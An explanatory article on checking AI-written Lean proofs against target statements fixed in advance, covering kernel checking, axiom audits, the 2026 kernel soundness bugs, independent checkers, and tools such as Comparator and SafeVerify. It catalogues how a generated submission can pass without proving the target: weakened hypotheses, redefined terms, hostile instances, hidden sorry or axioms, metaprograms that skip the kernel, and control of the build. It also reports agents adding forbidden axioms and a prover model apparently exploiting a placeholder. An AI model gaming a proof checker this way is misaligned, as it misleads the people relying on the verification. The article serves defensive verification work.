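# Formal verification of machine-generated proofs against statements fixed in advance

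## What a proof assistant checks, and what it means to fix a statement first

Formal verification of machine-generated proofs means using a computer to check mathematical proofs that an AI system has written. The program that does this is called a proof assistant. People use it to write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it tests mechanically whether each proof establishes its statement. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Because the program checks every logical step, it can confirm a proof that no human has read. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement attached to it, so an AI system free to choose or alter that statement could pass by proving something easier than what people wanted. To prevent this, someone else can write the statement beforehand and make sure the system can't change it.

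Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while he was at Microsoft, and mathematicians now use it more than any other proof assistant. Its community library of formalised mathematics, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a machine-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long and was generated in 11 days.

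### A small theorem in Lean

de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk by the system's creator, includes a proof that the square of an odd number is odd. It starts from a definition:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `Prop` marks the result as a proposition, something to prove or refute. The line says what "odd" means: there exists a k such that n equals 2k + 1. It proves nothing. Applied to 13 it yields a true proposition, and applied to 14 a false one that is just as well formed. Then comes the theorem, given here with shorter names:

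```
theorem odd_square : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨m, h⟩
  simp [h, odd]
  exists 2 * m * m + 2 * m
  lia
```

The statement, "if n is odd, then n times n is odd", is the part between the colon and the `:=`. The rest is the proof. Each of its four lines is a tactic, a command that transforms what remains to be shown. `intro` unpacks the assumption into a number m and the fact that n = 2m + 1. `simp` substitutes 2m + 1 for n in the goal, which is now to find a k such that (2m + 1)(2m + 1) = 2k + 1. `exists` supplies a value for k, and `lia`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, confirms that both sides equal 4m² + 4m + 1.

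To state the theorem without proving it, an author can replace the four tactics with `sorry`. Lean still compiles the file, with a warning, but records the gap as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, which the command `#print axioms` reveals. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, accepts only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also warns against mistaking a statement for its proof, because anyone can define and name the statement that 2 + 2 = 5.

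Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3 has type `Nat`. Propositions are also types, and an expression of type `odd 3` is a proof that 3 is odd. Such a proof pairs a number k with a proof that 3 = 2k + 1. A proof of `odd n → odd (n * n)` is a function that turns any proof that n is odd into a proof that n times n is odd, and the tactics above build that function. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims, much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a list of names. De Moura also shows a failed proof of `odd 3` that uses 2 as the value of k. Lean rejects it because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. The proposition is still true, since k = 1 works, so a rejection shows that the proof is wrong but not that the statement is false.

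Checking a proof this way is far easier than finding one. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), for example, studies laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x for a single operation ◇. One law implies another exactly when a finite chain of substitutions, each using the first law, turns the left side of the second into its right side. Anyone can check a given chain step by step, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of laws whether a chain exists. Proofs can be hard to find even for short laws. The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) forces all elements to be equal, and every known proof of this came from a computer-assisted search.

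An easier check can still require a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the blog Xena, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof on his own machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Before Lean checks a proof, it translates the user's text into a much simpler core language. This step, called elaboration, also fills in what the user left implicit, such as the fact that n in the theorem above stands for any natural number. The tactics run during elaboration, and the result is a proof term, the complete formal object. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks whether the term proves the statement. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel can be so small because the core language is simple.

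This design lets untrusted programs write proofs. A reader has to trust only the kernel, however complicated a tactic is and even if an AI system produces the whole proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that this holds only if someone exports the finished proof and checks it separately. Otherwise, the reader is also trusting the elaborator and the parser.

The kernel rejects a proof that elaboration has garbled, but if elaboration garbles the statement, the kernel may accept a sound proof of something else. A contributor to Lean Zulip, the Lean users' forum, calls this extremely unlikely, because the garbled statement would have to be valid in Lean and still be provable in the way its author expected. That judgement is about accidents, and it is less reassuring when a program tries thousands of variants until one passes.

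### The generate-and-check loop

Lean responds at once, so an AI system can use the check while it works. The system that writes the proof, called the generator, proposes a version and Lean compiles it. If a step fails, Lean returns an error and the remaining goal, and the generator revises the proof and tries again. Suppose it attempts the theorem above with 2m² + m in the `exists` line. `lia` would then have to prove 4m² + 4m + 1 = 4m² + 2m + 1, which holds only when m is 0, and the error would show where the attempt failed. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the division of labour as exploration by the AI and verification by Lean. Because a single success is enough, the generator can fail on almost every attempt, but it will also tend to find any gap in the check by chance.

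The historical example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which joined a language model to AlphaZero, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that had mastered chess, shogi and Go. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training. A separate model translated about a million informal problems into formal statements. AlphaProof searched in Lean for a proof or a disproof of each, and the language model trained further on every verified proof.

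People translated the six problems of the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, into formal statements by hand before the search began. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

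The hand translation mattered more in the contest than it would have in training. A badly translated training problem does limited harm, because a system can still learn from a correct proof of the wrong statement. In the contest, such a proof would have solved a different problem from the one set.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by April 2026 two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He found it with help from Anthropic's model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The proof is about 17 million lines long.

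### What "fixed in advance" means

Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, but nobody would find that interesting. A verified proof is no more valuable than the statement it proves, so it matters where the statement came from.

A statement is fixed in advance if someone other than the proof generator wrote it, finished it before the generator started, and stored it where the generator cannot change it, along with every definition it uses and the exact version of the library that supplies them. The statement and all its definitions together are called the target statement. It is kept in a trusted file called the challenge file, which typically has `sorry` where the proof would go. The generator's files are called the submission, and nobody needs to trust them.

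*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib in March 2025, twenty months before Alpöge's release. Other people put that statement in its own file only after the release, but it still counts as fixed in advance, because its content came first and the new file imports only Mathlib and refers to what was already there. A contributor to Lean Zulip argues for challenge files like this one, with no imports from outside Mathlib, because they give everyone a clear target.

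Write access matters because a generator that is stuck on a proof could change the statement instead. For example, adding the assumption that n = 1 would make the theorem about odd squares trivial. The definitions need the same protection. If the generator redefined `odd` as `∃ k, n = k`, every number would be odd, and the proof would be worthless even though the line stating the theorem had not changed. A reader can quickly inspect the definitions behind an elementary theorem, but those behind other theorems can take serious effort to read. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines by Xena's count.

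Freezing the library version also protects against changes in Lean and Mathlib. Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib typically absorbs many changes a day, so a file that compiles today may not compile next year, and a name in it could later refer to a different definition. A Lean project therefore records which versions it uses. Besides naming the Lean and Mathlib versions, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. He also compared a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do) of the exported challenge with the one that a separate project had published.

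People can also use a rule to fix many statements at once. The Equational Theories Project took all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second. Volunteers and automated provers settled all of these questions between September 2024 and April 2025, and Lean checked each answer. Nobody could swap a hard question for an easier one, because the rule had already generated the whole list.

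In much work labelled "checked in Lean", the proof comes first and the prover's own side writes the formal statement afterwards. This order is natural for a mathematician who wants to test a finished paper, a use that Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recommends to colleagues with access to a frontier AI model. But it also means that the code can prove something different from what the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean files. Xena estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

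OpenAI never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, and the verification of a corollary is still valid. But a reader has to find out, paper by paper, what the code proves. If the prover's side writes the statement last, it can choose one that matches whatever it managed to prove, even with no intent to mislead. Fixing the statement in advance prevents this. Readers can then examine the statement once, before a proof exists, and check every later attempt against it.

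### Three questions about a successful check

When a generated proof passes, we still have to ask whether it is valid, whether it proves the statement fixed in advance, and whether that statement is the one people meant.

A proof's validity, its match to the target statement, and the target's match to the informal claim can each fail while the other two hold. A proof that 3 is odd because 3 = 2 · 2 + 1 is invalid, since 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. A proof about squares that relies on a doctored definition of `odd` is valid, but it does not prove the target. And if the person who wrote the target meant all integers, a valid proof about `Nat` would leave out −3. This is a case of misformalization, in which the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal claim.

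*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the result the day after Alpöge's release and addressed all three. As evidence of validity, it reported that dozens of people had compiled the library and several independent checkers had accepted the exported proof. It also reported that two separate tools had compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. The communities had no program to cite for the meaning of Mathlib's statement, so they relied on the experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it.

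## How the kernel certifies a proof written by a machine

The kernel determines whether a generated proof is valid. It takes a statement and a proof term, infers the term's type, and accepts the theorem only if that type is definitionally equal to the statement. Two expressions are definitionally equal when unfolding their definitions and computing turns both into the same expression. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel's check consists of inferring types, reducing expressions (carrying out the computations in them), and testing pairs of expressions for definitional equality.

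### A proof term worked by hand

Take the claim that 3 is odd, with the definition of `odd` given earlier:

```
theorem odd_three : odd 3 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The brackets and `rfl` are shorthand. Elaboration expands them into a term that looks, with some detail stripped out, like this:

```
Exists.intro (p := fun k => 3 = 2 * k + 1) 1 (Eq.refl 3)
```

`Exists.intro` builds a proof that some number has a property p. It needs a number and a proof that this number has the property. `Eq.refl 3` is the proof that 3 equals itself. The kernel proceeds as follows:

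1. It confirms that 1 is a natural number, as `Exists.intro` requires.
2. It works out what the last part of the term has to prove. Putting 1 for k in the property gives 3 = 2 · 1 + 1.
3. It infers the type of `Eq.refl 3`, which is 3 = 3.
4. It tests whether 3 = 3 and 3 = 2 · 1 + 1 are definitionally equal. It computes 2 · 1 + 1, gets 3, and finds that they are.
5. It concludes that the whole term has the type "there exists a k such that 3 = 2k + 1".
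6. It compares this type with the statement, `odd 3`. Unfolding the definition of `odd` gives the same expression, so it accepts the theorem.

The failed proof that uses 2 in place of 1 breaks down at step 4.

Longer proofs mostly apply one theorem to another. The term `odd_square odd_three` applies the earlier theorem about squares to the one just proved. The kernel looks up the type of `odd_square`, which is `odd n → odd (n * n)`, confirms that `odd_three` proves `odd 3`, and infers the type `odd (3 * 3)`. It would accept the same term as a proof of `odd 9`, because 3 · 3 computes to 9. It does not recheck the proof of `odd_square`. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a single false theorem can make every proof that depends on it worthless.

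### Why it does not matter who wrote the proof

The kernel checks a term in the same way regardless of where it came from. A bug in a tactic or a lemma invented by a language model therefore does not threaten Lean's soundness, because the resulting term will fail to type-check. Tactics, models and search programs are outside the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a successful check to show that a proof is valid.

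*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) models the generate-and-check loop as a program that proposes candidate proofs, tests each one, and gives up after some computable number of attempts. If the checker is sound, every proof the loop accepts is correct, even if the generator is poor. But the loop gives up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs, and no improvement to the generator can change that. If it failed on only finitely many, adding those to the program as a list of exceptions would give a method for deciding whether any statement is provable, and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no such method exists. A better model finds more proofs in a given number of attempts, but its failure to find one never establishes that none exists.

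The idea of separating search from checking is much older than Lean. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language in which an author could write out a mathematical text in full for a computer to check. Users of Robin Milner's LCF, a proof system of the 1970s, could instead write any search procedure they liked, but a program could create a theorem only by calling one of a few trusted functions, each of which applied a rule of logic. Isabelle descends from LCF.

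An LCF-style system can discard the steps of a proof once it has the theorem, so an outsider must trust the program that ran them. De Bruijn's approach keeps the proof as an object. The logician Henk Barendregt later coined the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a proof assistant produce proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic could then write that program and ignore the original system. Lean meets the criterion because it keeps proof terms and can export them. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) lists this feature together with the small kernel.

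### Axioms and the axiom audit

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from axioms, but it lets users declare new ones. An axiom in Lean is a name with a type but no definition or proof. A generator could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then cite that axiom as the proof. The kernel would correctly accept the term, because it has the type of the statement.

Lean itself has three standard axioms:

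- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has one, without giving a method for finding it. Lean derives the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false, with its help.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a definition groups them together, as 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

An axiom audit lists every axiom on which a theorem rests and compares the list with the permitted ones. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` produces the list by going through the theorem and everything it depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem even if a lemma it cites contains `sorry`. The audit reveals the `sorry`, along with any axiom that the generator has declared.

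Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that the audit command, `#print axioms`, is part of Lean's user interface and may have bugs. Niels Voss adds in the same forum discussion that Lean code can change what the command does. An auditor who does not trust the author should therefore check the exported proof with a separate program. For example, the independent kernel nanoda lets users choose which axioms to allow, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

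Some proofs add an axiom to make checking faster. An algorithm can settle many claims, such as that a particular large number is prime. The tactic `decide` proves such a claim by having Lean evaluate the algorithm step by step, and the kernel confirms the answer by its own reduction rules, which can be very slow. `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, compiles the algorithm to machine code, runs it and adds an axiom that asserts the result, so the kernel doesn't check the computation.

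Anyone who accepts a proof that uses compiled evaluation has to trust Lean's compiler and every library annotation that replaces a function with a faster version when the code runs. If the fast version and the original disagree on even one input, someone can use the difference to prove something false. Up to version 4.28, all these proofs showed the same axiom in an audit, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each computation, so a reader can see which results the proof assumes. External checkers can't verify these results because they have no access to the compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide`, which handles fixed-width binary numbers. For a generated proof, the simplest policy is to allow only the three standard axioms, which rules out compiled evaluation.

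Lean can also mark a false theorem as checked even when the kernel is not at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that received check marks because of a bug in a low-level string function.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

In the summer of 2026 several people, most of them working with AI models, found inputs for which the kernel did not follow its own rules. Such bugs can allow a proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof. Everything follows from `False`, so a generator with such a proof can prove any target statement without adding an axiom that would show up in the audit.

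Patrick Hulin found the first of these bugs with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on 22 July. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a malicious metaprogram (code that Lean runs while building a file) in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect proofs checked with Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for untrusted submissions, which examines the exported proof in a separate process.

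The next bug did get past Comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1. It relied on how the kernel handled nested inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its elements. The type is nested if those elements can sit inside another structure, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily converts a nested declaration into a simpler form. In some cases the conversion dropped part of the declaration before the kernel had checked it.

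Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar's file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did not have Lean's bug but had an unrelated one that the file also exploited. Nanoda's author had fixed that bug about a week before the Lean report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to upgrade both Lean and nanoda.

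The developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, indicates for most of the kernel fixes whether the problem affected Comparator users. Besides Kumar's bug, one confirmed soundness bug affected them. The kernel failed to recognise that some expressions might denote `Prop`.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found using the company's internal models. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) presents them as the main subject of the September release, but the fixes had already appeared on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026).

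One route used the kernel's record of past comparisons. The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to show that two equal expressions are equal. This is normally harmless, because at worst the kernel rejects a valid proof. But after finding that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, the kernel also recorded that *a* equals *c*, even where a direct test would not have found them equal. Its results therefore depended on the order of the comparisons. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this, and nanoda rejects both.

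Another false proof exploited a faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean restricts what a program can extract from a proof, and the fault let a crafted term avoid the restriction. Nanoda accepted this proof too. The developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, does not have the fault.

The last of the three was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts the references to each object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter and corrupt the object. Kernels that do not run on Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

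The consequences for proofs that Lean had already accepted depend on who wrote them. Selsam's three exploits all need deliberately constructed input, and Kumar's needs a metaprogram that sends a declaration straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would catch the error. So people who compile their own code have little reason to doubt their theorems. But the Lean Language Reference counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, even if nobody intended harm. A generator that can write metaprograms could find such a bug, and a reward for every accepted proof would also reward exploiting it. Anyone who accepted a generated proof with an older kernel should check its exported term again with a corrected one. A valid proof should pass without being rewritten.

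### Replay and independent kernels

Fixing known bugs does not show that there are no others. Kang and Kim note that nothing certifies that the current kernel accepts only real derivations. They suggest checking each proof again with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in a further theory, or keeping it small enough for people to inspect.

The least demanding second check is replay, which rechecks the stored proof terms from scratch in a clean kernel. Lean's tool for this, lean4checker, catches theorems that metaprograms have added without sending them to the kernel, as well as errors in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. But it uses the same kernel, so it has the same kernel bugs, and it doesn't check that the compiled files have a valid format. Comparator exports the proof to a separate format and validates that format before replaying the proof. In the discussion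 Rute started, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, argues that a full replay suits high-profile results but takes too long for an AI training loop.

Independent kernels protect against bugs in any one implementation. The official kernel is written in C++, Bailey's nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares these and other kernels. In February 2026 it had five checkers, as its organiser Joachim Breitner reported on Lean Zulip. By late November it had 36 entries, including kernels in COBOL, TeX and Solidity, though some entries were variants of one another. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest entry takes about one.

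The Lean Kernel Arena gives each checker 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. The official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97. So does lean4lean, but it also rejects seven of the valid proofs, according to the arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. That is inconvenient, but less serious than accepting an invalid proof, which defeats the purpose of checking. A kernel written by an AI agent accepts two of the invalid proofs, although its description in the arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts". The arena tests only for faults that someone has already thought of, so a checker with a perfect score may still have others.

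Separate programs can also share a mistake. Lean4lean had Kumar's bug because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Nanoda and the official kernel both had the faulty test for propositions. A second kernel helps most when its author worked independently. Even then, an adversary can look for a term that exploits a flaw in each kernel, as Kumar's did, though such a term is harder to find than one that exploits a single flaw.

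### Checkers with a proof of their own soundness

A stronger remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Such a proof usually interprets every Lean type as a set and every term as an element of that set, with `False` as the empty set. It then shows that whenever the checker accepts a term, the term's interpretation belongs to the set for its type. Since the empty set has no elements, the checker can't accept a proof of `False`.

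*Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a correctness proof for parts of a kernel, and the work exposed a soundness bug that the developers then fixed. A proof for the whole system is much harder. POPL's *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a summary of a January conference talk, describes the set-theoretic interpretation as intended but the soundness proof as not yet formalised. Two newer checkers, con-leche in Lean and con-ron in Rust, reportedly come with a formal proof of soundness relative to set theory. Both do well in the Lean Kernel Arena, where each rejects 94 of the invalid proofs, accepts 144 of the valid ones and declines to judge the rest. These results can't confirm the reported soundness proof, because the arena tests only how a checker behaves.

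A complete soundness proof would show that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts `False`, which implies that the logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If Lean's logic is consistent, the soundness proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, typically that certain very large infinite sets exist. Carneiro showed on paper in 2019 that an earlier version of Lean's logic is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when one adds, for each number n, the assumption that n such sets exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in those axioms, but nobody can rule one out by a proof from weaker assumptions.

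Kang and Kim stress that a correct checker and a consistent theory are separate requirements, since a flawless program could implement an inconsistent logic and a buggy program could implement a consistent one. They also explain that consistency is enough to make a proved theorem true when the theorem says that every number passes some finite test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a claim of this form. If Lean proved it but it was false, some even number would be a counterexample, and Lean could prove that too by trying every pair of smaller primes. Lean would then have proved both the conjecture and its negation, which a consistent theory can't do. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim of the same form. For more complicated statements, the theory also has to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

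A soundness proof also covers only a program's source code, while a computer runs a compiled version on physical hardware. The official kernel uses the GMP library for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until August 2026. The Lean Language Reference says that kernels without GMP would catch such errors. Running several kernels, built with different compilers, on different machines also guards against compiler bugs and memory faults. However, all of these kernels implement the same logic, so if that logic contained a contradiction, they would all accept it.

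## How a generated proof can compile without proving the target

Someone who runs Lean on a submission usually sees a report that the files compiled without errors. This means only that Lean processed every command and logged no error. For the submission to prove the target, Lean's final environment (the record of all definitions, theorems and axioms) must also contain a theorem with the target statement, and every name in that statement must mean what it means in the challenge file. The kernel, which checks only the terms sent to it, must have accepted the proof term, and the proof must rest only on permitted axioms. A file can compile even if one of these conditions fails.

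A submission can compile without proving the target because it is a program that runs while Lean compiles it. Lean reads a file from top to bottom, and each command can affect how Lean reads the next. Before the theorem, the submission can define terms, introduce notation, set options and run metaprograms. In a forum discussion opened by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss writes that a Lean file mixes trusted material, such as statements and definitions, with untrusted proofs. The untrusted code can "bleed into" the trusted code, for example by redefining addition. Metamath Zero, a proof assistant designed for adversarial use, keeps trusted and untrusted material in separate files.

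### Changing the statement or the terms in it

Suppose the challenge file asks for a proof that the product of two consecutive numbers is always even:

```
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_mul_succ (n : Nat) : even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry
```

A proof has to deal with two cases, because the factor of 2 comes from n if n is even and from n + 1 if n is odd. A submission could state this instead:

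```
theorem even_mul_succ (n : Nat) (h : even n) : even (n * (n + 1))
```

The added hypothesis `h` removes the odd case. If n = 2k, the product n(n + 1) equals 2 · k(n + 1), which completes the proof. The theorem has the right name and a correct proof, but it doesn't apply when n is odd, as in 3 · 4.

An added hypothesis can appear outside the theorem's own line. Lean's `variable` command can attach assumptions to theorems further down the file, and if those assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Rute mentions placing inconsistent variables before a theorem as one of the simpler ways to make a proof look believable.

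A submission can also leave the theorem's line exactly as it was and change the definition above it:

```
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Rat, n = 2 * k
```

`Rat` is the type of rational numbers, so k can now be a fraction. This makes every number "even". For example, 3 is "even" because 3 = 2 · 3/2.

A submission can also change a theorem's meaning through notation and instances. Lean interprets the symbol `*` by looking up an instance, a declaration that supplies the multiplication for a given type. A submission could supply an instance in which every product is 0. The theorem would then be trivial, because 0 is even, but its text and the definition of `even` would be unchanged.

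People and models also make such changes by accident. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, warn about Lean's `autoImplicit` option, which treats an undeclared name as a new variable. If a language model mistypes a name while writing a statement, the file may still compile, and people notice the error only when they find the statement trivial or impossible to prove. An agent that retypes a target while tidying a file could make the same mistake.

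### Getting past the check

A submission can also keep the statement intact but avoid proving it. The simplest way is to add an axiom or leave a `sorry`. Lean still adds a theorem with a `sorry` to the environment, so later code can cite it. A submission that imports the challenge file could cite the unproved target as its own proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors use the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check that a statement is well formed without adding it to the environment. Their automated checkers flagged 199 uses of an axiom or `sorry` in one benchmark of 325 problems, so the files that the generator receives can already contain this loophole.

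Searching a submission's text for `sorry` and `axiom` is not enough, because tactics can insert a placeholder without either word appearing in the file, and a metaprogram can build a declaration that no text search would recognise. *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark that the company Math Inc. released in March 2026, therefore uses a stronger test. It consists of theorems at the level of a qualifying exam for mathematics PhD students. Each problem has its own file with the necessary definitions and a single main theorem, which ends in `sorry`. A proof counts as valid only if Comparator accepts it against a copy of the original file, with only Lean's three standard axioms permitted.

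A declaration can also enter the environment without a kernel check. Lean has a debugging option that turns this check off, and Voss's history includes a forum discussion from March 2025 about using it to "prove" `False` without any axiom. The history goes back to September 2023, when Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to create a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not detect. Some users asked the developers to secure Lean's metaprogramming features against this, but that seemed impractical. Sebastian Ullrich suggested replaying the compiled file instead, and Voss believes this led to lean4checker.

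Finally, a submission may be a whole project that specifies its own Lean version, build settings and libraries. If the person checking it builds the project as delivered, the generator controls how its own proof is checked. It could edit a library file or select a Lean version with a known flaw. One such flaw, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, was behind the nonsensical Fermat proof that Trail of Bits displayed. An agent could also change the target's meaning unintentionally by upgrading Mathlib to fix a build error. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced mathematics, gives the agent a disposable copy of the project. The agent can read the challenge and the build settings, but the graders take only its submission files and use one fixed version each of Lean and Mathlib.

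### Proofs that compiled but failed SafeVerify

The history of SafeVerify, a tool that compares a compiled submission with the compiled problem file, gives some evidence of how often this happens. Its author wrote it after building a website where users could post theorems and have a machine check the proofs. According to Voss, people exploited that website, which may have led to the tool.

In December 2025 Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, posted results for coding agents on Lean problems. He had given Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, 50 problems from each of six benchmarks. It produced 139 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, and SafeVerify accepted 118 of them. Eleven of the 21 rejected solutions were for miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems. A second tally, by model, gave these figures:

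| Model | Compiled without `sorry` | Accepted by SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

About one in ten of the solutions that compiled failed. But Patel attributes most of the failures to `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and assumes the result is correct. He had never heard of it and had not told the agents to avoid it. Many of the uses were harmless, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. One use went against the spirit of the exercise. A 1990 Putnam problem asks for the number of pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} satisfying a certain condition, and the agent's whole proof was a single call to `native_decide`, with a comment that the search space was finite. A computer can check all of the roughly one million pairs, which a contestant could not do by hand.

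These figures mostly reflect a difference between the rules the agents followed and the rules the checker applied, and they are not evidence that agents rewrote targets. Some rejections may have been mistakes, since Rute pointed out in the same discussion that tools of this kind sometimes reject a correct proof over a trivial difference. A clearer warning sign in Patel's account is that Sonnet 4.5 occasionally introduced axioms even though he had told it not to.

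### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

The best-documented case of a model relying on a flaw in Lean dates from spring 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a theorem-proving model in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalised Putnam problems, and that the small model solved 13 that the large one could not. They presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that the small model often used two items from Mathlib's theory of cardinals (the sizes of sets, including infinite ones), and that the large model did not.

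Around 1 May, Wang Jingting, a Lean Zulip user, pointed out that both example proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. `apply?` searches the library for theorems that might fit the current goal and suggests them. It can also leave a placeholder in the proof so that the rest of the file can compile. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

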